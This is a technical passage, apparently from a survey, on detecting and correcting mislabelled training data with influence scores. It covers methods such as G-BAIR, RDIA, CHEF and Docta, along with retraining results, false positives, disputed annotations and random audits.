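Human review does best in both cases, and it can be fairly cheap. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgement for Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. Ten judgements of every comment for each of seven kinds of harm cost roughly two million dollars. The paper's automatic method flagged 4.82% of the toxicity labels, and ten new judgements of each would cost about $14,500.

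### Repeated flipping on a safety classifier

Mozes and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, tested automatic label flipping on conversational safety classifiers, which predict whether a remark would be acceptable in a friendly conversation. Crowd workers wrote sentences they considered offensive for a standard dataset, and offensive sentences that a classifier might misclassify as safe for an adversarial one.

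From each collection, the researchers drew 1,000 training remarks, half of them offensive, and flipped a random 30% of the labels. They then tuned a short prompt for each of three language models: T5 Base with 220 million parameters, T5 XXL with 11 billion and PaLM with 62 billion. Their repair method, G-BAIR, works as follows:

1. Train the prompt on the current labels.
2. Classify 500 validation remarks and keep the ones the model gets wrong.
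3. For each of these mistakes, find the three most influential training remarks, using TracIn with cosine normalisation.
4. Flip the labels of the 20 training remarks that come up most often.
5. Start again with the new labels, for ten rounds in total.

The table gives average precision on test remarks, a measure of how well the classifier ranks offensive remarks above acceptable ones. A random order would score about 0.10. "Similar meaning", a comparison method, picks the training remarks closest in meaning to the misclassified ones. The last column gives the share of the 300 flipped labels that G-BAIR found. All figures are means of three runs.

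| Remarks | Model | Correct labels | 30% flipped | Random choice | Similar meaning | G-BAIR | Recall of G-BAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | T5 Base | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 43% |
| Standard | T5 XXL | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Standard | PaLM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Adversarial | T5 Base | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 39% |
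| Adversarial | T5 XXL | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 38% |
| Adversarial | PaLM | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 39% |

Choosing examples at random found about 20% of the wrong labels, and choosing them by similarity in meaning found at most 22%. G-BAIR's recall couldn't exceed 67%, because it flipped 20 labels in each of ten rounds and so could correct at most 200 of the 300 wrong labels.

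For T5 Base on adversarial remarks, nearly all of the first 20 flips were correct, but the share fell in later rounds. If no remark was flipped twice, a recall of 39% means that the 200 flips corrected 117 of the 300 wrong labels. About 97 of the 180 flips in the last nine rounds were therefore correct, or 54%. Since the share was falling, the final rounds probably created more errors than they corrected. Over all ten rounds, the number of wrong labels would have fallen only from 300 to 266.

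Average precision nevertheless rose from 0.19 to 0.54, partly because the scores after repair come from the best round, not the last. This makes every method look better, including random choice, which seems to raise T5 Base from 0.31 to 0.39 although it can't be expected to help. G-BAIR's gains for the two T5 models are too large for this alone to explain. G-BAIR also picks labels that contribute to the classifier's mistakes, so correcting them probably helps more than correcting an average wrong label.

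Wrong labels lowered PaLM's score by only 0.11 to 0.13, so it had little to regain. G-BAIR recovered about half of that loss. On standard remarks, though, G-BAIR's score of 0.93 is hardly better than the 0.92 from the method based on similar meaning.

In further tests with T5 Base on standard remarks, flipping suspect labels tended to work better than removing the points, though removal also did reasonably well. A validation set of 300 remarks was about as useful as one of 3,000.

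All the planted errors were random, so the experiment doesn't test systematic errors, which the original labels may contain. One classifier wrongly judged a remark about bathing once a month to be offensive, and the training remark that most influenced this judgement was a plumber's joke about having a dirty job, labelled "not OK". If annotators often labelled jokes about dirt this way, the error would be systematic, but Mozes and colleagues didn't count such cases.

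### Estimating what a new label would do

G-BAIR flips the labels that come up most often. In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) instead estimate how each new label would change the loss on trusted examples.

As the previous section explained, flipping a label from 1 to 0 in logistic regression adds the example's features x to the total gradient. Removing the example adds only (1 − φ)x, where φ is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Flipping therefore has 1/(1 − φ) times the estimated effect of removal, in the same direction, or ten times the effect if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%. The advantage of flipping over removal is greatest when the model has already learned the wrong label.

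The RDIA method relabels every training example whose influence score on the trusted set exceeds a threshold. With more than two classes, it replaces the loss −log φ with −log(1 − φ) for these examples, which trains the model to give the recorded class a low probability without trying to find the correct class.

Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling harmful examples gives a lower test loss than removing them. However, the proof adds up the estimated effects of separate changes, so it doesn't guarantee the result when the estimates are poor or many labels change together. In one of their own experiments, on 11,684 images of two handwritten digits with no planted errors, RDIA relabelled 530 images at a low threshold, and the test loss rose from 0.025 to 0.090. At a higher threshold it relabelled only 71, and the loss fell to 0.021.

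Kong and colleagues fitted two-class logistic regressions to ten datasets without planted errors. Relabelling suspect points gave a lower test loss than removing them on nine of the ten, typically by 1% to 4%, and an equal loss on the tenth. For an eight-layer neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, relabelling lowered the loss from 0.77 to 0.61, while removal slightly raised it. For the simpler LeNet, relabelling raised the loss from 1.16 to 1.26. Kong and colleagues suggest that LeNet fits these photographs too poorly for the harmful ones to be identified.

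The gains were much larger with planted random errors. With half of the digit labels flipped, the loss without repair was 0.69, the same as for tossing a coin, and RDIA lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.09. But two-class labels carry no information when half of them are flipped, so the repaired classifier must have learned the difference between the digits from the trusted images. The five methods in the main tests don't include the obvious comparison, a classifier trained on the trusted images alone.

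Another experiment varied the number of trusted images, with 40% of the labels flipped. Without any repair, the test loss was 0.52. The last column of the table shows results for a method that selects training examples by their influence, which is a form of reweighting.

| Trusted images | RDIA, loss on trusted images | RDIA, test loss | Selection by influence, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
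| 200 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Relabelling did better than selection in every row of the table. But with 100 trusted images, RDIA's test loss was five times its loss on those images. RDIA chooses labels that lower the loss on the trusted set, so a developer who judges the repair on the same set will greatly overestimate how well it worked.

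### Cleaning weak labels in small batches

Labels from automatic rules often come as probabilities, such as 70% positive and 30% negative. Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2020), in *Chef*, designed a method for choosing which of these weak labels to clean. Training gives a weak label less weight than a checked one, for instance γ = 0.8 instead of 1. For each example z with weak label ỹ, and for each class c, CHEF calculates

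−∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z, c) − γ∇L(z, ỹ)),

where L(V) is the loss on the trusted set V. This estimates how the trusted loss would change if z received the definite label c and full weight. CHEF picks the examples with the most negative values and suggests the class that produces them. A person can check the suggestion, or the developer can count it as one vote among several annotators.

After a small batch of corrections, the program updates the model and calculates new scores. This matters because the program scores each correction separately, so the 100 corrections with the best individual scores may not be the best set of 100.

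Wu and colleagues tested CHEF on three sets of medical images with random weak labels and three crowdsourced datasets. They used logistic regression on features from pretrained networks and cleaned 100 labels in batches of ten. The F1 scores below are for CHEF's suggestions without human review.

| Data | Approximate number of training examples | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, cloudy lungs | 78,000 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
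| Eye scans, diabetic damage | 31,000 | 0.557 | 0.558 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 38,000 | 0.524 | 0.530 |
| Fashion photographs | 29,000 | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| Facts about public figures | 38,000 | 0.660 | 0.661 |
| Tweets about airlines | 12,000 | 0.649 | 0.670 |

Most of the gains are tiny, as we would expect from cleaning less than 1% of the labels, and only the gain on tweets is large enough to matter much. The suggested labels were fairly accurate, matching the reference labels for 95, 89 and 79 out of 100 examples in the three medical datasets, respectively. For tweets, they also produced a better classifier than the crowd workers' labels, which raised F1 to only 0.658. The weak labels on the medical images were random, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether CHEF finds labelling rules that are consistently wrong.

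### Automatic correction of safety datasets

Zhu and colleagues relabelled real safety data on a much larger scale. Their tool, Docta, compares each text's label with those of the most similar texts. It uses how often these labels agree to estimate how many in each class are wrong, then corrects about that many, starting with the labels that have the least support from similar texts.

Docta changed labels in 11 datasets. Seven are versions of Civil Comments, one for each kind of harm, and four contain conversations with chatbots. On average, it changed 6.16% of the labels, from 2.2% for obscenity to 15.1% for conversations from Anthropic. People didn't verify all of these changes, so the figures aren't measured error rates.

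Preparing the Anthropic conversations for classification introduced a systematic labelling error. The original labels record which of two conversations is more harmful, but Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" even when both were harmful. They estimate that about half of the resulting labels were wrong before correction and about 23% afterwards. But the correction changed only 15% of the labels, so it can't have lowered the error rate by more than 15 percentage points. The estimate depends on how well neighbouring labels agree, and the correction makes them agree more, so it is poor evidence of how many errors remain.

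Retraining gives better evidence. For general toxicity, BERT and GPT-2 were trained on the original labels and on the corrected ones. The table gives their F1 scores, in percent, on four kinds of test data.

| Test labels | BERT, original | BERT, corrected | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the training labels | 69.8 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| Only those that Docta left unchanged | 72.5 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 73.7 |
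| Disputed cases decided by ChatGPT | 65.7 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| Disputed cases decided by people | 47.3 | 53.9 | 41.3 | 55.2 |

In the first row, the two versions of each model are scored against different test labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of which one is better. The second row leaves out every case where Docta disagreed with the original label, including those where Docta was wrong, which may favour the corrected version. The last row is the most convincing because people made the decisions. But Docta had flagged half of the 2,000 comments in that test, so the scores don't represent performance on ordinary comments.

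The gains on unchanged test labels varied widely. BERT's accuracy rose by about one point or less on three of the conversation datasets, but from 48.0% to 63.2% on the Anthropic conversations, where the model had learned nothing useful from the original labels. F1 for severe toxicity, which is rare, rose from 8.3 to 26.5.

### Retraining on naturally occurring errors

Recent experiments with real label errors have had mixed results. The most encouraging are in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, which removed the images flagged by its gradient-based method (described earlier) and retrained in 22 settings with human, web or random label errors. Test accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.6 points on average. On the ten-class photographs with the worst human labels, the two networks gained 11.6 and 17.0 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images changed accuracy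 by less than two points, so the gain came from the choice of images.

On correctly labelled data, the method removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

For one of the networks, they compared three ways of choosing what to remove, averaged over 11 settings.

| Removed examples | Precision | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the gradient method | 93.7% | 90.2% |
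| The same number with the highest loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Flagged by confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |

Confident learning was less precise but led to the same accuracy. It removed up to 2.8 times as many examples, so it probably caught more of the wrong labels, which would make up for the correctly labelled examples it also removed.

These retraining tests didn't include planted class-dependent errors, but a separate detection test did. When 40% of the labels in each affected class were changed to a similar class, the gradient method's precision was about 95% on both datasets, compared with 77% and 56% for confident learning. At 56% precision, automatic relabelling would add more errors than it fixed unless it found the right class for at least 79% of the wrong labels it flagged.

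Removal did worse on real photographs of signs and other text. *SELECT* (2025), which introduces a method for finding faulty transcriptions, reports that accuracy mostly fell after the baseline methods removed suspect examples but consistently rose after the new method did. The new method led one rival by only about 0.3 points after each had removed 24,000 examples.

In handwriting recognition, *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports a modest gain from removing faulty samples. In the collection with the most errors, 8.5% of training samples were faulty, and retraining without them lowered the share of misread characters in the test data from 9.4% to 8.8%. Cleaning the evaluation data changed the measured error more than cleaning the training data did.

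The clearest failure involves labels that are wrong for a systematic reason. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) uses data on 870,514 apps to predict which ones Google will remove for breaking its rules. But the labels record only whether an app was still in the store at a second visit. An app that its developer withdrew therefore has the same label as one that Google banned, and a spam app that Google hasn't caught yet is labelled "stable".

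Dobles Montalvan and colleagues applied three detectors. One flags unusual apps, another flags apps whose nearest neighbours have the opposite label, and the third flags apps that a classifier labels differently. Removing the flagged apps never improved the model, and performance fell further as they removed more. This was true even for the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged.

Some of these flags may still be right. Removed apps that two security tools had confirmed as harmful were flagged only 0.43 times as often as expected. But the test labels came from the same two visits to the store, so a model that learned to recognise rule-breaking would lose points on harmless apps that had been withdrawn. The detectors may also have removed useful examples, and without correct test labels we can't tell how much each problem contributed.

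In another test, a model trained only on flagged apps ranked ordinary test apps mostly backwards, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.25. This is weak evidence that the labels were wrong, because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict those of similar apps. A model trained on such a selection would learn a reversed pattern even if every label were correct.

### Why recall doesn't predict the gain

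Recall counts every wrong label equally, but some corrections change many predictions and others change none. In the earlier subgroup of 200 examples with 160 wrong labels, a classifier that predicts the most common label gets the whole subgroup wrong. Correct labels become the majority only after a developer removes more than 120 wrongly labelled examples, a recall above 75%. If the developer flips the wrong labels instead, this takes more than 60 corrections, a recall above 37.5%. At a recall of 50%, removal would leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, while flipping would correct nearly all of them.

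If the same 160 errors are scattered, even finding all of them may improve performance very little. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports something similar for handwritten digits, where accuracy was already close to its maximum before cleaning, so there was little to gain even when the method found the mislabelled points.

Imperfect correction also widens the gap. In their benchmark, Pickler and colleagues assume that every detected error receives its correct label. They argue that real relabelling mistakes would affect all detection methods proportionally and so leave the methods' ranking unchanged. This is doubtful, because a method that mainly finds ambiguous examples gives annotators harder cases than one that finds obvious slips.

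Average accuracy can hide the effect of a successful repair. The subgroup is only 2% of the data, so repairing it completely would raise overall accuracy from the 93.1% calculated earlier to 95%. Han and Tsvetkov could see the effect of their corrections because they tested veiled insults separately.

The repair can look harmful if the test labels contain the same errors. If 80% of the subgroup's test labels were wrong, measured accuracy over all inputs would fall from 94.7% to 93.6%, even though the repair worked perfectly.

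A developer therefore needs correctly labelled test cases from the affected subgroup, separate from the trusted cases used to compute the scores and from any cases used to choose a threshold or decide when to stop. A random test set of 1,000 would contain only about 20 members of this subgroup, so the developer will usually have to deliberately collect more of them.

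## When the method blames the wrong training points

Removing or relabelling flagged training points helps only if enough of them have wrong labels. An influence ranking puts some points at the top even when every training label is correct. Inaccurate influence estimates in deep networks explain some of these false positives, but others would remain even if every score were exact.

### Reference cases with wrong labels

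In the ten-record example with nine wrong labels, the method finds the mislabelled records when the trusted case is labelled correctly. If the trusted case is wrongly labelled 1, its gradient is −0.1 rather than 0.9. Each mislabelled record then scores −0.01 and the one correct record scores +0.09, so the developer would investigate the correct record.

A large reference set can contain some errors without causing this reversal. Suppose a share w of the reference cases is mislabeled, and the developer averages the scores over all of them. The average gradient is t − w, so each mislabeled training record scores (t − w)(1 − t) and each correctly labeled one scores −(t − w)t.

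| Wrong training labels among ten | Wrong reference labels | Score, wrong record | Score, correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | +0.09 | −0.81 |
| 9 | 50% | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | all | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| 1 | all | −0.81 | +0.09 |

The order is right as long as w is below t, which in this example is the share of wrong labels in the training set. The reference labels therefore have to be more accurate than the training labels on the same kind of input. If the same annotators applied the same mistaken rule to both sets, w equals t and every score is zero.

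Training and reference labels often share errors. When Penquitt and colleagues had people re-annotate Pascal VOC, the new annotations contained 8.0% more objects in the training set and 9.2% more in the validation set, so the original annotators had missed objects at a similar rate in both. Deng and colleagues point out that validation data for recommendation systems often have the same systematic errors as the training data.

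Developers usually choose reference cases from the classifier's apparent mistakes. Scattered errors in the reference labels are most concentrated among those cases when the classifier is accurate. Suppose the correct label is 0 for all ten training examples and for every reference case. If only one training label is wrong, the classifier predicts 0, so its apparent mistakes are the reference cases labelled 1, and all of those labels are wrong. If nine training labels are wrong, the classifier predicts 1, and its apparent mistakes are the reference cases labelled 0, whose labels are correct.

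ImageNet shows how large this effect can be. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel its 50,000 validation images, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotations to check the apparent mistakes of 66 classifiers. By his slightly different count, 11.1% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. A developer who picks mistakes shared by many classifiers as reference cases, hoping for the clearest evidence, could end up with mostly wrong labels.

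Other common test sets have errors too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten of them, then checked flagged examples by asking five crowd workers about each one. They estimate an average error rate of 3.3%, with 0.15% for handwritten digits, 2.9% for film reviews and 10.1% for a collection of quick drawings. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples.

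Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the models that best matched the original labels were among the worst at matching the corrected ones. Of 34 models, the large NASNet ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic errors. This is plausible, but every corrected label was a ResNet-50 prediction that the workers had accepted, so the comparison favours models that resemble ResNet-50.

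The remedy is to have someone check each reference label without seeing the recorded label or the prediction. The number of cases needed depends on the method. Jain and colleagues found faulty documents with ten corrected examples, and Min and colleagues' results levelled off at 50 to 100 cases per bias. *LAVA* (2023), which compares the training data as a whole with a validation set, needs far more. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 25% of labels wrong, 5,000 validation images worked nearly as well as 10,000, but the detection rate fell by more than half with 2,000 or fewer. Few developers could check 5,000 labels carefully for every new problem, so a small set aimed at one known mistake is more practical.

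*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small validation set with wrong labels is reliable for choosing between models. This makes sense for scattered errors. If 20% of two-class labels are flipped at random, a classifier with 90% true accuracy scores 74% and one with 80% scores 68%, so the better one still scores higher. The argument doesn't apply to a subgroup in which most of the validation labels are wrong, because following the wrong rule raises measured accuracy there.

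Shared errors also make repairs hard to judge. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues flipped the labels of the Google Play apps that all three detectors had flagged, the largest change in the area under the ROC curve was a drop of 0.0055. Those apps are under 1% of the data and the test labels have the same faults, so this result is weak evidence about whether the flips were right.

### Mistakes with another cause

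A classifier can get a correctly labelled reference case wrong even though all its training labels are right. Zhang and colleagues built three such situations and ran DUTI on each. DUTI proposed label changes in all three, and all of the changes were wrong.

Influence scores can flag correct labels as harmful when the model is too simple for the data, such as when it can draw only straight lines but the true boundary between the classes is curved. Suppose ten training records have the feature value −1, ten have 0 and ten have 1. The middle ten correctly have the label 1, and the others correctly have the label 0. The best straight line is flat and outputs 1/3 everywhere, so the classifier gets a trusted case with the value 0 wrong. Each of the twenty outer records has an influence score of +0.22 on that case and so looks harmful. Relabelling all twenty would correct the mistake, but their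 new labels would be wrong.

To check for this, a developer can train a more flexible model on the same labels. If the flexible model gets the reference cases right, the original model was probably too simple. In the example, a model that can fit a curve reproduces all thirty labels and classifies the trusted case correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a situation in which the trusted cases were in a region with hardly any training data, so the model had to extrapolate. Its prediction there depended on distant examples, and DUTI could alter that prediction only by changing those examples' labels. A developer can measure how far each trusted case is from its nearest training examples and compare this with the usual distance between neighbouring examples. If a trusted case is unusually isolated, collecting and labelling new examples like it is a better use of time than rechecking old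 ones.

In the last situation, the labels were inherently uncertain and the model was flexible enough to fit every one of them. Suppose that half of all loan applicants with a certain profile repay. A very flexible model may predict that a new applicant will default because the most similar past applicant did. If the new applicant repays, the past applicant's record looks harmful, although both labels are correct. Retraining with a stronger penalty on complexity, or on several random halves of the data, is a way to check for this. A prediction that changes from one half to another probably reflects chance. Collecting more labels for similar cases also helps, because if those labels split evenly, no classifier could be reliably right.

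These checks take time, so it is worth first inspecting a few dozen top suspects mixed with randomly chosen examples of the same class. If the suspects are mislabeled no more often than the random examples, the cause is probably something else. Zhang and colleagues also advise looking for other causes if an expert finds that none of the flagged labels is wrong.

Repairing the wrong fault can do more harm than discarding the example. Deng and colleagues tested an older method that guesses the type of fault from clusters of influences and applies the matching repair. On seven of their 11 datasets, it did worse than discarding examples with harmful scores. On data about bank customers, for example, accuracy was 83.9% after repair and 85.6% after discarding. Several of the other differences are small, but the researchers attribute the pattern to wrong diagnoses, which lead to repairs that add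 new errors to the data.

### Rare and difficult examples

A correct label can look wrong because few other training examples resemble the one it describes. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of a photo taken from an aeroplane's cockpit, looking out over the runway. Confident learning flagged its label, "airplane", but crowd workers confirmed it. Of the 5,440 ImageNet labels that the method flagged, the workers judged 2,524 correct.

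*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies a particularly valuable type of rare example. Many datasets contain a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with a class without defining it. If nearly all the seagulls appear in front of the sea, a classifier can learn to recognise the sea instead. A seagull in a desert contradicts this shortcut, much as a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data, so both tend to have high self-influence.

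They ranked training examples by self-influence and flagged as many as there were counterexamples to the shortcut. With fully trained networks, precision was mostly below 25%. That is poor for finding counterexamples, but they made up only 0.5% to 5% of the data in most of these datasets, so they were still heavily over-represented among the flagged examples. Self-influence picks out counterexamples less precisely than wrong labels because a seagull in the desert still looks like a seagull, and a fully trained network has partly learned what seagulls look like.

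Precision in finding correctly labelled examples that contradict the shortcut was higher early in training, when a network has learned the shortcut but little else. Scores from early checkpoints can expose wrong labels that the network later memorises, but they also place more of these correctly labelled examples near the top of the list of suspected label errors.

Jung and colleagues used the counterexamples to improve their models. They scored each example after five passes through the data and took the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class. They did this with three differently initialised networks, kept only the examples that all three selected, and then trained the original model further with extra emphasis on those examples. The table shows accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own kind of image distortion, except in the test images, where distortion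 and class are unrelated.

| Counterexamples in the training data | Ordinary training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.2% | 49.3% |
| 2% | 29.0% | 40.8% |
| 1% | 24.9% | 33.5% |
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 26.6% |

Nobody deleted any counterexamples in this experiment, but the second column suggests that deleting nine tenths of them from the first dataset, leaving about 0.5%, would probably lower accuracy from about 40% to about 20%. On photographs of land and water birds, where the background is the shortcut, the further training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 68.7% to 87.6%. But when the data contained almost no shortcut, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6%.

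A list of suspects can be precise overall and still include most of a small group of correctly labelled examples. Suppose 10,000 examples include 200 scattered wrong labels and 100 correctly labelled examples of a rare kind. A list of 300 suspects contains 180 of the wrong labels, 80 of the rare examples and 40 others. Its precision is 60%, far above the 26% at which the earlier formula starts to favour removal, but deleting the list would leave only 20 rare examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that a minority class or group might disappear from the filtered data altogether.

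Guo's results show that an image can be hard to classify without showing a rare object. When he ranked the ImageNet validation images by the 66 classifiers' average confidence in the label, 42% of the lowest-ranked 3.8% were correctly labelled. Many of the correctly labelled images that every classifier got wrong showed several objects, so the classifiers may have named an object other than the labelled one.

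Before deleting anything, a developer can count how many suspects come from each class and known subgroup. If the suspects make up 3% of all examples but 80% of those from one subgroup, either the subgroup has a systematic labelling error or its members are unusual. Someone has to look at the examples to tell which. Trusted examples from the subgroup also help, because training on a correctly labelled rare example should lower the loss on them, while training on a wrongly labelled one should raise it. Deng and colleagues' DeMix uses this difference. On photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men, its F1 for identifying examples from under-represented groups was 71.8, compared with 56.0 for the older method.

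### Labels that people dispute

Suppose the ten identical records are ten copies of a remark, and five annotators sincerely consider it offensive while five consider it harmless. Whether the remark is labeled harmless or offensive in the trusted set, each of the five labels that disagree has an influence score of +0.25. The developer can use the scores to see which annotators disagree with the trusted set, but not whether any of them made an error.

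Two works on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, take opposite views of labels that annotators disagree on. Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *INFFEED*, treat the disagreement as an impurity. They train a model on most of the training data, find the examples that most influence its predictions on the remaining posts, and relabel those posts by a vote among the influential examples. This raised the F1 score of a BERT model from 0.622 to 0.653. But they measured the gain against a single reference label per post, so it shows that the model agreed better with those labels, not that the replaced labels were wrong.

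*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The overlap between two annotators' highlights, measured as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted, averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators who disagreed had evidently read the same words and judged them differently. This is good evidence against inattention but weaker evidence against systematic error, because an annotator who misunderstood the definition of hate speech would also highlight the right words.

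It helps to ask whether the annotator had a valid reason for the label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts carelessness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults as errors, and ambiguity and differences in human judgement as legitimate variation. It cites a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections of chatbot preferences, and that fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were pure error. At those rates, someone who changed every disputed label would override a legitimate judgement at least three times as often as they fixed a mistake.

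Disagreements caused by unclear guidelines fall between mistakes and differences in judgment. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) groups them with mistakes, because clearer instructions can resolve them, and separates out cases where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The disagreement between crowd workers and medical experts about including drug doses seems to come from unclear guidelines. Either rule would work, and the crowd workers' labels were errors only under the experts' rule, so a developer has to choose a rule before counting such errors.

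Collecting more labels for each example can separate careless slips from real disputes. If each annotator has a 10% chance of hitting the wrong key, a clear majority soon emerges. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites research in which annotators still disagreed about logical inference between sentences as researchers collected more ratings.

Asking the annotators is more direct. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed part of their work while looking at the other annotators' choices. They corrected their own errors and recorded the likely source of each disagreement. One category covered disagreements that followed from an earlier one, since two people who disagree on whether a comment is toxic will also disagree on later questions about it. The annotators reviewed only a small part of the data because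 the process takes a lot of work. Seeing the others' choices might also have persuaded some of them to give up a defensible view.

When annotators' backgrounds are known, the statistical model *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) can use them to filter out unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. If older and younger annotators consistently read a slang term differently, the model should keep both readings but discard one annotator's random answers. On artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. However, if everyone in one group received the wrong instructions, their shared error would look just like a legitimate difference.

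When annotators still disagree about an example, a developer can record the share who chose each label instead of forcing a single label. Penquitt and colleagues recorded their new annotations this way, as a probability for each class. A remark that half the annotators consider offensive would then have a target of 50%, and neither half's labels would count as errors.

### Mistakes nobody has noticed

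Tracing starts from a known mistake. If nobody has tested the classifier on veiled insults, the reference cases will include none, and the labels that cause it to misjudge them may never get a high score. Methods that need no reference case don't solve this, because self-influence favours the most common label in a group, and scores are zero when the whole group is mislabelled the same way. Jain and colleagues therefore caution that failing to find errors doesn't prove there are none.

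Northcutt and colleagues measured how many label errors a detection method can miss. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet picture from each class that had both, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for crowd workers. They found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images in the whole set were unflagged, most of the errors were among them. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the set's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

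These figures imply that confident learning flagged only about a quarter of the faulty labels. More than half of the faulty labels it missed were on pictures that showed both the labelled object and another one, which many people wouldn't call errors. Without such pictures, the overall error rate is about 9%, close to the later estimates of 11% and 12%, and confident learning's recall rises to about a third.

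Only a random audit gives this kind of information, because it includes labels that no method flags. If 300 randomly chosen labels are all correct, a developer can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 1%. But the overall rate can be low even when most of the labels in a small group are wrong. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples includes a subgroup of 20, of which 16 are mislabelled, and all the other labels are correct. An audit of 300 random labels has a 61% chance of finding no errors. Checking any five labels from the subgroup is certain to reveal at least one error, since only four are correct.

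Auditors should therefore also sample from each annotator, labelling rule, data source and relevant group of people. This may require information that the classifier never sees, such as the ages that Zhang and colleagues removed from the loan data. Auditors can also test the classifier separately on correctly labelled cases from each subgroup. In the earlier subgroup, where 160 of 200 labels were wrong, a classifier that follows the most common label would get all of 20 such test cases wrong. This is much easier to notice than a two-point drop in overall accuracy. Both approaches depend on someone thinking of the right subgroup.

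An audit also fails if the auditors share the original annotators' misconception. Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't correct systematic ones. They had to revise their definitions during the work because new problems kept appearing, although they had expected guidelines based on earlier research and continuous communication with trained annotators to be enough. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to theirs in about half the cases. In the other half the annotators were right, so disagreement with a model is a good reason to recheck a label but not to change it automatically.

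Finding even one error in an audit can be enough to start tracing the others. If all ten records are wrong, every influence score is zero. After an auditor corrects one and the developer retrains the model, t falls to 0.9, and each of the other nine records has a score of +0.09 when the corrected record is the reference case.
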